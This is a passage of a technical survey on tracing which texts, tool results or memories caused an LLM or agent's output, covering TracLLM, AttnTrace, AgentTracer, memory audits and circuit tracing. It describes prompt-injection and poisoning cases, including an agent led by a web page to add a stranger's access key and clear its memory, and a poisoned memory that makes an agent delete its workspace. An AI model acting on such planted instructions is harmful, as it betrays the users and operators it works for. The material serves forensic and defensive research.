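Handwritten text inserted into a transcript can also mislead. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects. An agent that ignores an inserted warning might therefore have acted on the same thought if it had generated the thought itself.

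### Cost, chance and tools that can't be rewound

Scoring a fixed transcript takes much less computation than generating continuations. The chains of reasoning in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. With 100 continuations per sentence, each averaging about half the length of the chain, explaining one chain requires generating roughly 30 million tokens, while AttriCoT would need fewer than 200 forward passes. For an agent, each continuation also includes tool calls. The failed runs in *ReplayRCA* had a median of 59 steps, so testing every step in a run of that length, with five continuations and five controls per step, would take 590 partial runs.

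Five continuations also give only a rough estimate of a single step's effect. With five runs each, the difference between two success rates can have a standard error of up to 32 percentage points. Even with 100 runs each it can be 7 points, and testing every step of a 59-step run would then take 11,800 continuations. Turning off random sampling doesn't solve the problem, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same input depending on what else the server is processing. Shah found that a local model did replay exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

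Small differences matter because runs diverge quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), a web agent could no longer take the action it had originally chosen. At the next step, it chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared about half their words. A rerun can show that the outcome changed, but after runs diverge this much, their later steps can't be matched one to one to see how.

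The environment must also return to the state it was in at that step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states of a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. Runs restored from a snapshot differed from the original in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The snapshot had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every run matched. The final grade never changed, and they did not test whether the mismatch would mislead a real agent.

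Canale and Soulis avoid such errors by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result is identical to the recorded one. This works because their shop is simulated. With real tools, a sent email can't be unsent, and a live booking system will have changed by the next day. Shah leaves tools with real side effects out of scope. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out a different problem with editing only the transcript. If the agent has already paid a refund, a history with the refund removed no longer matches the customer's account.

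When a full rerun is impossible, it may be enough to resample only the next action. *AGORA* (2026) does this to learn which past steps can safely be removed from an agent's history. It samples the model's next action eight times, four with a past step in the history and four without, and compares the actions without carrying any of them out. The same approach could show, without issuing a refund, whether the airline agent would still promise one if the insurance record were removed. But it would miss the effect of the second lookup, because the test ends before the agent gets the result.

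## Can attribution locate the document or tool output that misled a model?

When a model gives a false answer or an agent takes a harmful action, someone has to find the text that caused it, perhaps among hundreds of passages. This forensic search starts from an output known to be wrong, because a user reported it or a fact-checking system flagged it, and works back to a document that can be deleted or corrected.

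The text that misleads a model may be there by accident. Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results, once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke on Reddit was among the sources. Attackers may also plant it. In prompt injection, they put an instruction in a web page, email or file, and the model follows it as if the user had given it. In knowledge corruption, they add false documents to a collection that the model's software searches.

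### Halving the context until the culprit is left

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, adapt single-pass scoring to this search. If the investigator wants five texts back, the method works as follows:

1. Halve the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups of texts.
2. Score each group's contribution to the recorded output.
3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
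4. Halve each remaining group and return to step 2, until every group is a single text.

With 50 retrieved documents, the first round scores eight groups of six or seven. Three more rounds follow, with at most ten groups in each.

TracLLM runs this search three times, scoring the groups differently each time. One search uses the probability of the output when the group is the only context, another uses the leave-one-out score, and the third uses a modified Shapley value estimated from 20 random orders. The modified value averages only the largest 20% of a group's gains across those orders, which Wang and colleagues call denoising. Each search returns five texts with their scores. TracLLM doubles the leave-one-out scores to make them comparable with the others, takes each text's highest score from any search as its final score, and reports the five texts with the highest final scores.

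The earlier example of five documents that state the same fact shows why this helps. Each document had a Shapley value of only 0.16 because it has an effect only when it comes first, which happens in one order out of five. Averaged over its best fifth of orders, each document scores 0.8. The five scores now add up to 4.0, five times the real effect, so they can't be read as shares of it. That is acceptable when the aim is to find every bad document. In one test with five false documents, denoising raised the precision of the Shapley version from 0.78 to 0.90.

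For the pizza case, Wang and colleagues collected 303 comments from the Reddit discussion and had Llama 3.1 8B score them against Google's answer, and TracLLM ranked the joke comment first.

### Why similar texts share the attention

Largely the same group later replaced most of this computation with attention weights in *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025). Attention within a passage tends to fall on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest add noise to a plain average. AttnTrace therefore averages attention over only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most.

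The other problem arises when several texts push the model towards the same output. An attention head gives token j the weight

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\beta_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta_i}}$$

where β measures how well a token matches what the head is looking for. Because the weights add up to 1, m tokens that match equally well can get at most 1/m each. Five copies of a planted sentence can therefore each look weaker than one copy would. Wang and colleagues prove a looser limit for tokens that are similar but not identical. They also confirmed the effect on HotpotQA by replacing clean documents with false ones while keeping the context the same length. The largest weight on any false document's tokens fell as the number of false documents rose.

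To counter this, AttnTrace scores a random 40% of the texts, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If five of 50 documents are false, a subset that includes one of them will also include about 1.6 of the other four on average, so attention is divided among fewer texts. The published formula divides each text's total by 30, not by the number of subsets that included it, so the scores also depend on how often each text happens to be drawn. A text drawn 15 times would score 25% higher than an equally influential one drawn the expected 12 times.

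### Precision, recall and seconds

Both papers use the same six sets of questions. For three, the researchers picked five random places in a long document and inserted an instruction there to give a chosen wrong answer, then divided the document into 100-word passages. For the other three, they added five false documents per question to a collection of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and the software retrieved 50 texts per question. Each method returned five texts. Precision is the share of these that were planted, and recall is the share of planted texts that the method returned. The table gives precision, recall and seconds per case for Llama 3.1 8B.

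| Questions | Average context | Each text alone | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 11,214 words | 0.94, 0.77, 4 s | 0.94, 0.77, 404 s | 0.99, 0.81, 22 s |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 18,409 words | 0.95, 0.83, 5 s | 0.96, 0.84, 645 s | 0.96, 0.85, 44 s |
| QMSum (meetings) | 10,614 words | 0.98, 0.77, 4 s | 0.98, 0.77, 359 s | 0.99, 0.78, 19 s |
| NQ (general questions) | 50 texts | 0.87, 0.87, 2 s | 0.89, 0.89, 144 s | 0.96, 0.96, 9 s |
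| HotpotQA | 50 texts | 0.77, 0.77, 2 s | 0.80, 0.80, 135 s | 0.95, 0.95, 8 s |
| MS-MARCO (web searches) | 50 texts | 0.74, 0.75, 2 s | 0.78, 0.79, 96 s | 0.89, 0.89, 6 s |

Recall on the long documents is better than it looks, because a method that returns five passages can't find all the planted ones. An inserted instruction sometimes runs across two passages, so a MuSiQue document has about six planted passages on average. Leave-one-out did badly throughout, with recall between 0.13 and 0.34, as expected when removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others.

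TracLLM's results are hardly better than scoring each text alone, which takes a few seconds, because each planted text was enough to mislead the model on its own. TracLLM's longer search is more useful when no single planted text is enough. In another test, one planted text contained the wrong answer and a second told the model to use it. Scoring each text alone found 14% of the planted texts in long documents and 36% in retrieved ones, while TracLLM found 95% and 91%. In a repeat of this test, AttnTrace found 98% in long documents in 21 seconds and 99% in retrieved ones in 9 seconds.

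Investigators don't usually know how many bad texts to look for. Wang and colleagues suggest removing the five that TracLLM finds, running the model again, and repeating this if the output stays the same. With ten planted instructions, TracLLM ran 2.11 times on average and reached a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.80. Rerunning the model also checks whether the removed texts caused the output. With three false documents per NQ question, the model gave the attacker's answer 50% of the time. Removing the five texts that TracLLM found lowered this to 7%, close to the 5% with no false documents.

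Asking a model to cite the texts behind its answer takes far less computation, but planted text can influence the citations too. The precision of GPT-4o's citations on NQ fell from 0.88 to 0.50 when the false documents also addressed how the model should cite them.

### Why a planted cause is easier to find

Attribution is much better suited to these tests than to explaining ordinary answers. The researchers planted the cause, so they know the correct result, whereas someone annotating a conversation has to judge what each claim depends on. The planted text also has a large effect. The model rarely gives the chosen wrong answer without it, so memory can't account for much of the effect, and the true documents in the context support a different answer.

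The misleading text can often also be identified from its wording. On MuSiQue, comparing the meaning of each passage with that of the output was enough to reach a precision of 0.72. When Wang and colleagues used TracLLM on ordinary NQ answers, a second model judged that the top-ranked text supported the answer 77% of the time. A text can support an answer without having influenced it, so this isn't an accuracy rate, but it suggests that the planted cases are easier.

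A small open model can also stand in for a closed one when attributing an output. In a test with three planted instructions in each MuSiQue document, Llama 3.1 8B found 87% to 92% of the planted passages behind wrong answers from eight OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek models, including GPT-5. In another case, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden request for praise. AttnTrace, again using Llama, ranked the passage with that request first after 36 seconds. An explicit instruction probably affects most models similarly, but the source of a routine claim in a conversation may depend more on the model.

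AttnTrace's advantage did not hold in Tang and colleagues' customer-service conversations, where its recursive graphs were less accurate than those from plain attention. One possible reason is that retrieved documents still make sense when 60% of the others are missing, but the turns of a conversation may not.

### Following an agent's departure from its task

An injected instruction can make an agent take several harmful actions, and an investigator needs to find them all. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a user has asked to copy a software release to a code repository. A web page it reads leads it to add a stranger's access key to the account and later to clear its own memory. Someone notices the cleared memory, but the key is more urgent because the stranger can still use it. The two actions share no file name or other value, so matching the text of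 tool calls and results wouldn't connect them.

AgentTracer compares what the agent did with what the user asked for:

1. Start from the suspicious action and take the part of the log between it and the user's most recent request.
2. Use the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the page, file or request that prompted it.
3. Expand the user's request into a list of permitted actions, targets and conditions. Sending a file, for instance, also permits finding and reading it, but not sending it to someone else.
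4. Mark each call that breaks one of these limits.
5. Follow the marked calls back from the suspicious action. If the first of them was prompted by outside content, report that content as the source.

Yao and colleagues tested this on logs of successful attacks from two existing benchmarks. The 356 logs from AgentDyn cover daily life, code hosting and online shopping, and each contains one to eight harmful calls. The 936 from InjecAgent cover finance, device control, cloud storage and other areas. The researchers sampled 300 logs from each benchmark and hid them in five months of ordinary logs, with 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls.

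AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the planted text entered in 93.33% of the AgentDyn cases and 95.00% of the InjecAgent cases. On average, 93.56% of the calls on the path it reconstructed belonged to the attack, and the path included about 90% of the attack's calls. In a comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer located 94% of the entry points. The next best method located 76%, and the coding agent Codex, asked to investigate the raw logs, located 70%.

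The task is easier than the volume of ordinary logs suggests, because the investigator already knows which action was harmful and the first step discards everything before the latest user request. When Yao and colleagues instead had a language model search the entire history for the relevant part, accuracy fell only from 91% to 89%, although the search used 51% more tokens. Comparing calls with the list of permissions mattered far more, as accuracy fell to 64% when a language model instead judged whether each call fitted the request.

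AgentTracer relies on the agent's written reasoning rather than measuring how much a page affected the model's probabilities. That reasoning may leave out a real influence, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, accuracy fell to 74%, so the method would probably do worse on agents whose reasoning isn't recorded.

### When the harm comes later

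In the document tests, the model gives the wrong answer directly from the prompt that contains the planted text. But an agent might copy a planted instruction into a plan and act on the plan ten turns later. A single pass could then attribute the action to the plan rather than the planted instruction, just as it credits an assistant's restatement of a customer's record. AgentTracer examines only part of the log, and that part excludes the planted text if the user sends another message between it and the harmful action.

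Stored memory separates cause and effect further. In *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026), an agent stores a harmful command as if it were a user's maintenance preference, then retrieves it in a later session and deletes its own workspace. Tracing the deletion within the later session leads only to the memory, so an investigator also needs the record of how the memory was written to find the outside text the command came from. AgentTracer could in principle follow such a link, and it located more than 85% of the entry points in a trial with 45 cases of this kind. Yao and colleagues consider the trial too small to generalize from and left it out of their main results.

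*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify harmful memories by removing each retrieved memory in turn, running the agent again and checking whether the harm stops. It combines this result with a second score for memories that contradict similar ones. When an attacker had planted 20% of the memories, deleting the entries with the highest combined scores reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 70% to 0% in question answering. In a shopping task where 15% were planted, the success rate fell from 83.3% to 0%.

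Rerunning alone left the attack working 32% and 48% of the time because planted memories can replace each other. In the shopping task, the software also repeats the memory search after each removal, so it can retrieve another planted entry in place of the removed one. The combined method failed for the same reason once about a quarter of the memories were planted. The attack then succeeded 60% of the time in question answering and 87% in shopping, because the planted memories agreed with each other and no longer looked out of place. Tan and colleagues suggest that in that case, restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory may be better than deleting entries.

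Sometimes the log doesn't show how the bad text arrived. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, examine a research agent that used a false document from its knowledge base. The log listed the agent's plan and the web pages it visited, but not the function call that loaded the document. Even after they used the log to narrow the search, 1,518 calls in the source code could have introduced it. Their tool, Origin, groups calls by the kind of source they read from, and it identified the right call in all eight incidents they studied. But if nobody recorded which file that call loaded, the tool can only show developers where to add logging.

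### Influence is not malice

An attribution score measures how much a text affected the output, regardless of who wrote it or why. Suppose a sentence in a tool result tells the airline's agent to waive a fee, and the agent obeys. That sentence could get the same high score whether the airline's policy team wrote it or a stranger planted it. The email that Qian and colleagues traced was clearly an attack because of what it asked for, rather than its score.

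TracLLM and AttnTrace also return five texts whether or not anyone planted one. If only one of the five is harmful, the other four are false leads. The AttnTrace paper therefore adds a separate detector, which checks only the three texts with the highest scores. DataSentinel, an existing detector for planted instructions, flagged every clean document when it checked the whole text. When it checked only the texts AttnTrace selected, it flagged 6% of clean documents but missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the type.

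Some defences use influence as a warning sign while an agent is running. *CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out to proposed actions. It reports that the user's request normally has the most influence, but that a single outside passage has more when an injection succeeds. However, a legitimate task can produce the same pattern. For example, if a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the amount and payee have to come from the file.

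*Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measured this on 29 legitimate decisions. Evidence from the user had the most influence in 75% of cases where the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to get it from a tool. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. Even so, a rule that blocks actions driven mainly by tool results would stop many of the tasks that people use agents for.

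*AttriGuard* (2026) instead tests whether outside text had more influence than the user's task warrants. This is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it requires judging what the user authorised, which the scores can't show. AgentTracer makes this judgement explicitly, but departures from the user's request still proved to be poor evidence of an attack. In 100 logs with no planted text, it marked 38 of 394 links between steps as departures. On review, 13 of these were false alarms, and in the other 25 the agent had strayed from the request on its own.

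## Can circuit tracing follow a computation across a long context?

An attribution score can show that a tool result affected an agent's action without showing what the model did with it. In the airline conversation, the model may have promised a refund because it read in turn 24 that the customer was eligible, or it may have combined the insurance record with the health reason again. Circuit tracing can in principle distinguish these cases because it follows the computation inside the network. But researchers have mostly used it on prompts of a sentence or two, and contexts of thousands of tokens create problems that don't appear in short prompts.

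### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes it at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position that passes from one layer to the next.

MLPs are hard to read because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replace them with transcoders, which they train to imitate the MLPs using sparser and more readable units. From an MLP's input h, a simple transcoder computes

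$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here z lists how active each transcoder feature is, and ŷ approximates the MLP's output. Training penalises both errors in ŷ and active features, so only a tiny fraction of features are active on any one token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from a single layer's residual stream but helps to reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

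Replacing every MLP in this way gives a replacement model. The largest version for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was a hard one, because it used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, errors can build up from layer to layer, and an explanation of the replacement model might not apply to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt:

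1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, its MLP outputs and the factors it uses to normalise (rescale) the residual stream.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder, and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
4. Choose an output token and work backwards, computing how much each earlier feature, input token and error term contributed to it. Repeat this for the features.
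5. Remove the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, because the error terms add back any difference between the two. It may still respond differently from the original if the prompt or a feature changes.

### What an edge measures

The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are input tokens, active features, error terms and candidate output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, every route between two features is linear, so the edge from source s to target t is

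$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

In words, an edge is the source's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. The edges into a feature add up to its total input hₜ (apart from any constant term), and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. For features, the connection strength is

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

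The first factor is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and the last is what the target reads. J describes how the frozen network carries a signal from the source to the target, both along the residual stream and through attention heads.

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the words' initials, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of the "DAG" features receives 2.0 from "Digital", 1.5 from "Analytics", 1.0 from "Group" and −0.5 from an error term, for a total input of 4.0. If its threshold is 3.0, removing "Digital" switches the feature off entirely, although "Digital" supplied only half of the total. So the edges sum exactly to the feature's input but don't directly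 give the effect of removing one of its sources.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a case where the graph reveals more than a score for each input word could. Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contains features for "accountant", which the model hasn't written yet, and these lead to features that promote "an". In cases where the model had correctly chosen "an", setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. Scores for the input words would credit "financial records" but leave out the planned word that connects that phrase to "an".

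Such experiments are necessary because a graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that their graphs were reasonably good at predicting how changing a feature affects the next few layers, but much worse at predicting its effects many layers later. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which introduced a public library for making the graphs, says they "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. According to Knowledge Atlas, a website of notes on AI research, about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight.

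### From a sentence to 7,000 tokens

Ameisen and colleagues report millions of edges even for short prompts, and around a hundred active features per token position. At that rate, a 7,000-token transcript would have about 700,000 active features. Nearly 250 billion pairs of features could have an edge between them, and storing a two-byte number for each pair would take about 490 gigabytes.

Hanna and Ameisen keep only the 7,500 most influential features so that the graph fits in memory. If other transcoders also have about a hundred active features per token, any text longer than about 75 tokens would exceed this limit, and the graph of a 7,000-token transcript would include only about 1% of the active features.

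Leaving out features may lose less than it seems to, because most of a long conversation has little effect on any one word. Hanna and Ameisen estimate each feature's influence on the output as they work backwards, and they expect the features they leave out to matter little. This is plausible for their short prompts, but a long transcript could contain sources that act through many weak features. For example, an airline's instruction to be accommodating might slightly affect every reply without having a strong path to any one word. The limit on features would tend to remove that instruction before it removed a booking number that the model copied.

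Further pruning makes the graph small enough to read. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They then merge similar features by hand. They tried automatic grouping, but no method worked for all the cases they wanted to explain.

The number of error terms also grows with length, since there is one for each layer at each position. A model with 32 layers would have 224,000 of them on a 7,000-token transcript. No edges lead into an error node, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user disguises a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal. Database records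 and long identifiers could cause the same problem if the transcoders saw little such text in training.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can explain an output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them. To explain why the model answered, you have to know that those features could have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin". An airline investigating why its agent didn't check the refund policy would need a similar comparison, perhaps with a version of the conversation in which the agent did check.

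### One graph, one token

Each graph explains the model's choice at one position. A refund promise of 20 tokens would need 20 graphs, and the earlier assistant turns that led to it could need hundreds more. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph takes a minute or two to compute for Qwen-3 14B on their short prompts. At that speed, graphing a 200-token reply would take three to seven hours, not counting the extra time needed for a longer transcript or for reading the graphs.

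Most of those graphs would be uninteresting. In "your insurance will provide a full refund", the word "full" matters far more than "will". But much of the graph for "full" might explain why some description of the refund came next, rather than why that description was "full". Hanna and Ameisen found that features for the planned word accounted for only a small part of the influence on "a" or "an", and suggest that much of the rest came from features that promote an article without favouring either form. Tracing the difference between the scores for "full" and "partial" would be closer to what the customer wants to know.

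Like fixed-transcript scoring, the graph for "full" treats every earlier word as given. It can connect "full" to text from before an assistant turn, because the features the model computed over the word "eligible" in turn 24 can have edges from the insurance record in turn 9. But it can't show why the model chose "eligible".

### Knowing what moved but not why

Freezing attention is a bigger limitation in a transcript than in a short prompt. The graph shows what information a head carried from one position to another, but not why it attended there, because the attention pattern is held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this made the graph essentially useless.

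In one prompt, someone recalls how much they enjoyed their visits to Aunt Sally, and the next sentence breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a direct edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to "Sally" because the name had followed "Aunt" before.

Suppose an airline's agent has looked up two bookings, and the customer asks for the seat number on the second one. The graph may show that the agent copied "31C" from the second record without showing why it didn't copy "12A" from the first. If the customer's words "the second one" acted only by directing attention, the graph would have no path from them to the answer. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly directed attention.

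Frozen attention is therefore poorly suited to finding which turn an answer depends on. Circuit tracing could miss a turn in which the user only chooses between options, such as "the other card", but still find the record the user chose.

Some attention heads specialise in distant text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes these retrieval heads, which earlier work had tied to long-range dependencies, and lists the internal mechanisms of long-context models as an open research area. Identifying such a head narrows the search but doesn't explain why it attended to one record and not another.

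### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining the score a head gives to a position before attention turns the scores into weights. The score depends on the residual stream at two places: the query position, where the model is working, and the key position, which it may attend to. If each is a sum of features with activations a and directions u, the score is

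$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j \left(u_i^{\top} W u_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Each term in the sum pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. The table applies this to the two bookings, with invented numbers.

| Query feature and key feature | "12A" in the first booking | "31C" in the second booking |
|---|---|---|
| "seat wanted" and "seat number" | 3 | 3 |
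| "second booking" and the booking's place in the order | −1 | 2 |
| Total score | 2 | 5 |
| Attention weight, if these are the only positions | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The seat pair contributes most to the score for "31C", but it adds the same amount to the score for "12A", so the choice between them depends entirely on the other pair. Listing only the largest terms for the position the model chose would therefore give the wrong explanation.

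Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method gives the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but it has no automatic way to pick out the terms that kept attention away from the alternatives. The problem gets worse as the context grows. If the conversation had 7,000 other positions that each scored 0, the weight on "31C" would fall from 0.95 to 0.02, even though its own score hadn't changed. A head that retrieves the seat number from a long transcript must therefore give nearly all other positions much lower scores, and a full explanation has to include what keeps those scores low.

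A score is also only useful if it belongs to a head that mattered. Kamath and colleagues measure how much each head h contributes to an edge, and call this its head loading:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\cdot \alpha_h(p_s, p_t)$$

The expression in brackets measures how well the head turns the source feature's direction into the target's, and α is the head's attention weight between the two positions. Computing this is difficult when features are several layers apart, because a signal can pass through different heads on the way. If each layer has 32 heads and the signal can also skip attention, there are 33³, or about 36,000, routes through three layers.

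Kamath and colleagues describe the residual stream with a separate set of features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. The drawback is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. They also tried multi-token transcoders, described on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, as a substitute for attention layers. Each feature in these transcoders has its own mixture of attention heads. But errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the explanation.

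### What the pairs reveal in short prompts

For "Aunt Sally", the method found heads that favour names, especially those of aunts or uncles. Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with the highest loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what those heads read at "Sally". The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending, so changing one head at a time could make each look unimportant.

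Another experiment compared the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" with a version that used "red". The edges from the word "banana" came from broadly similar features in both cases, which did not explain why the model answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The difference came from the attention heads. One set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they clashed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. An agent that checks a customer's statement against a database record might use similar heads, and an ordinary attribution graph would include the record but not show whether the model found a match.

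In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, attention heads attended to the right option, B, because "correct answer" features were active on it. Kamath and colleagues then tried to trace how the model had recognised the right year, but error nodes hid the inputs from other positions. The method therefore explained why the model chose B once those features were active, but not how it recognised B as correct.

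These prompts are a few dozen words at most, and some simplifications that work on them would fail on a transcript. The analysis of "Aunt Sally" left out the effect of position, which Kamath and colleagues expect to matter when the context contains several names with titles. An agent often has to use the latest of several results, for example when it looks up a booking before and after changing the seat. The two records may differ little except in the seat and where they appear in the transcript.

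A label given to an attention head on one prompt may not fit it on another. A head can behave quite differently on broad data than on a specific dataset, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread's description of HeadVis, a tool for examining heads. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) try to avoid starting from long lists of feature pairs by looking for a few interpretable components in the space where queries and keys interact. They find that attention scores are high when query and key features align within these components.

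### Training the model to attend to less

Attention would be easier to explain if a model used less of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training an existing model with a gate between every pair of positions in every head. A closed gate blocks the connection completely. Training minimises the expected number of open gates, provided that the model's prediction loss stays below a limit:

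$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\left[\,|A_\ell|\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{loss} \le \tau$$

A is the table of open gates at layer ℓ, θ stands for the model's parameters, and τ is the limit, set close to the original model's loss. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, kept 0.22% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. OLMo also largely retained its scores on other benchmarks.

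Draye and colleagues found much smaller circuits in the sparse models. They needed 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version to explain 90% of the model's behaviour when it copied a letter from a repeated sequence. Across all their tasks, circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections between positions.

Attribution graphs also became easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the link between "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. On average, 90% of an edge's strength passed through 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. Closed gates contribute exactly nothing, so the software could skip them and work out which connections carried the edges in minutes per graph instead of hours.

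These savings would be very useful for transcripts, but the training sequences were only 64 tokens long for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. At 512 tokens, keeping 0.44% of connections leaves each token with one or two per head. If the percentage stayed the same at 7,000 tokens, each token would have at least 15. The number might also stay near one. But a model that learned to discard connections in short texts might have discarded the ones it needs to find a fact from twenty turns earlier, and the benchmarks don't show whether it did.

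Training transcoders for OLMo took too much computation, so the graph results come only from GPT-2. The method also changes the model it explains. A company could train and deploy a sparse agent, but it couldn't use that agent to establish how the original model reached a refund decision last month, because two models can make similar predictions through different internal computations.

### One small graph per sentence

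Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, leave the model unchanged and trace fewer tokens. They want to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For each sentence of the reasoning, their method does the following:

1. Discard the tokens that the model was most certain about.
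2. Replace each remaining token in turn, let the model finish the sentence again, and measure how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change.
3. Keep a few tokens that combine large changes with high uncertainty.
4. Build an attribution graph for the last of these, using only features at the selected positions as sources.

A trained network compresses each sentence's graph into a list of numbers, and the method then joins the sentences into a larger graph. The method does the same with the model's ordinary internal states over the written text, then measures how far the two larger graphs differ. It treats a big difference as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful.

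Selecting tokens made tracing practical on longer reasoning. Shen and colleagues' method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV, an earlier detector that traces every position, and used about half the peak memory. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four question sets, on a processor with 80 gigabytes. Shen and colleagues' detector agreed with human labels on 69% to 78% of the chains, depending on the question set, while the best earlier method for each set reached 57.5% to 73.7%. Without the network that processes the graphs' structure, accuracy fell to between 60% and 71%, so the circuits seem to contain useful information.

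The joined graph, however, connects each sentence to the next and links sentences whose lists of numbers are similar. These links don't establish that one sentence affected another, so the graph doesn't trace influence through the reasoning. As Shen and colleagues describe the procedure, each sentence's graph also takes only the question and that sentence as context, so it includes no earlier reasoning. High accuracy as a detector doesn't show that the graph follows the computation from one sentence to the next, which the path sums of CAGE and similar methods are meant to do.

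The first three steps could still help with a transcript, because they offer a way to choose which of a turn's tokens to explain. But taking the last selected token is a weak rule. In "a full refund to your original card", it might lead us to explain the card and not the refund.

### Joining graphs at turn boundaries

Some published graphs connect a user's message to the model's reply, as in the multiple-choice question. None of the graphs in these studies covers several assistant turns or a tool call, and it is unclear whether anyone has published one that does.

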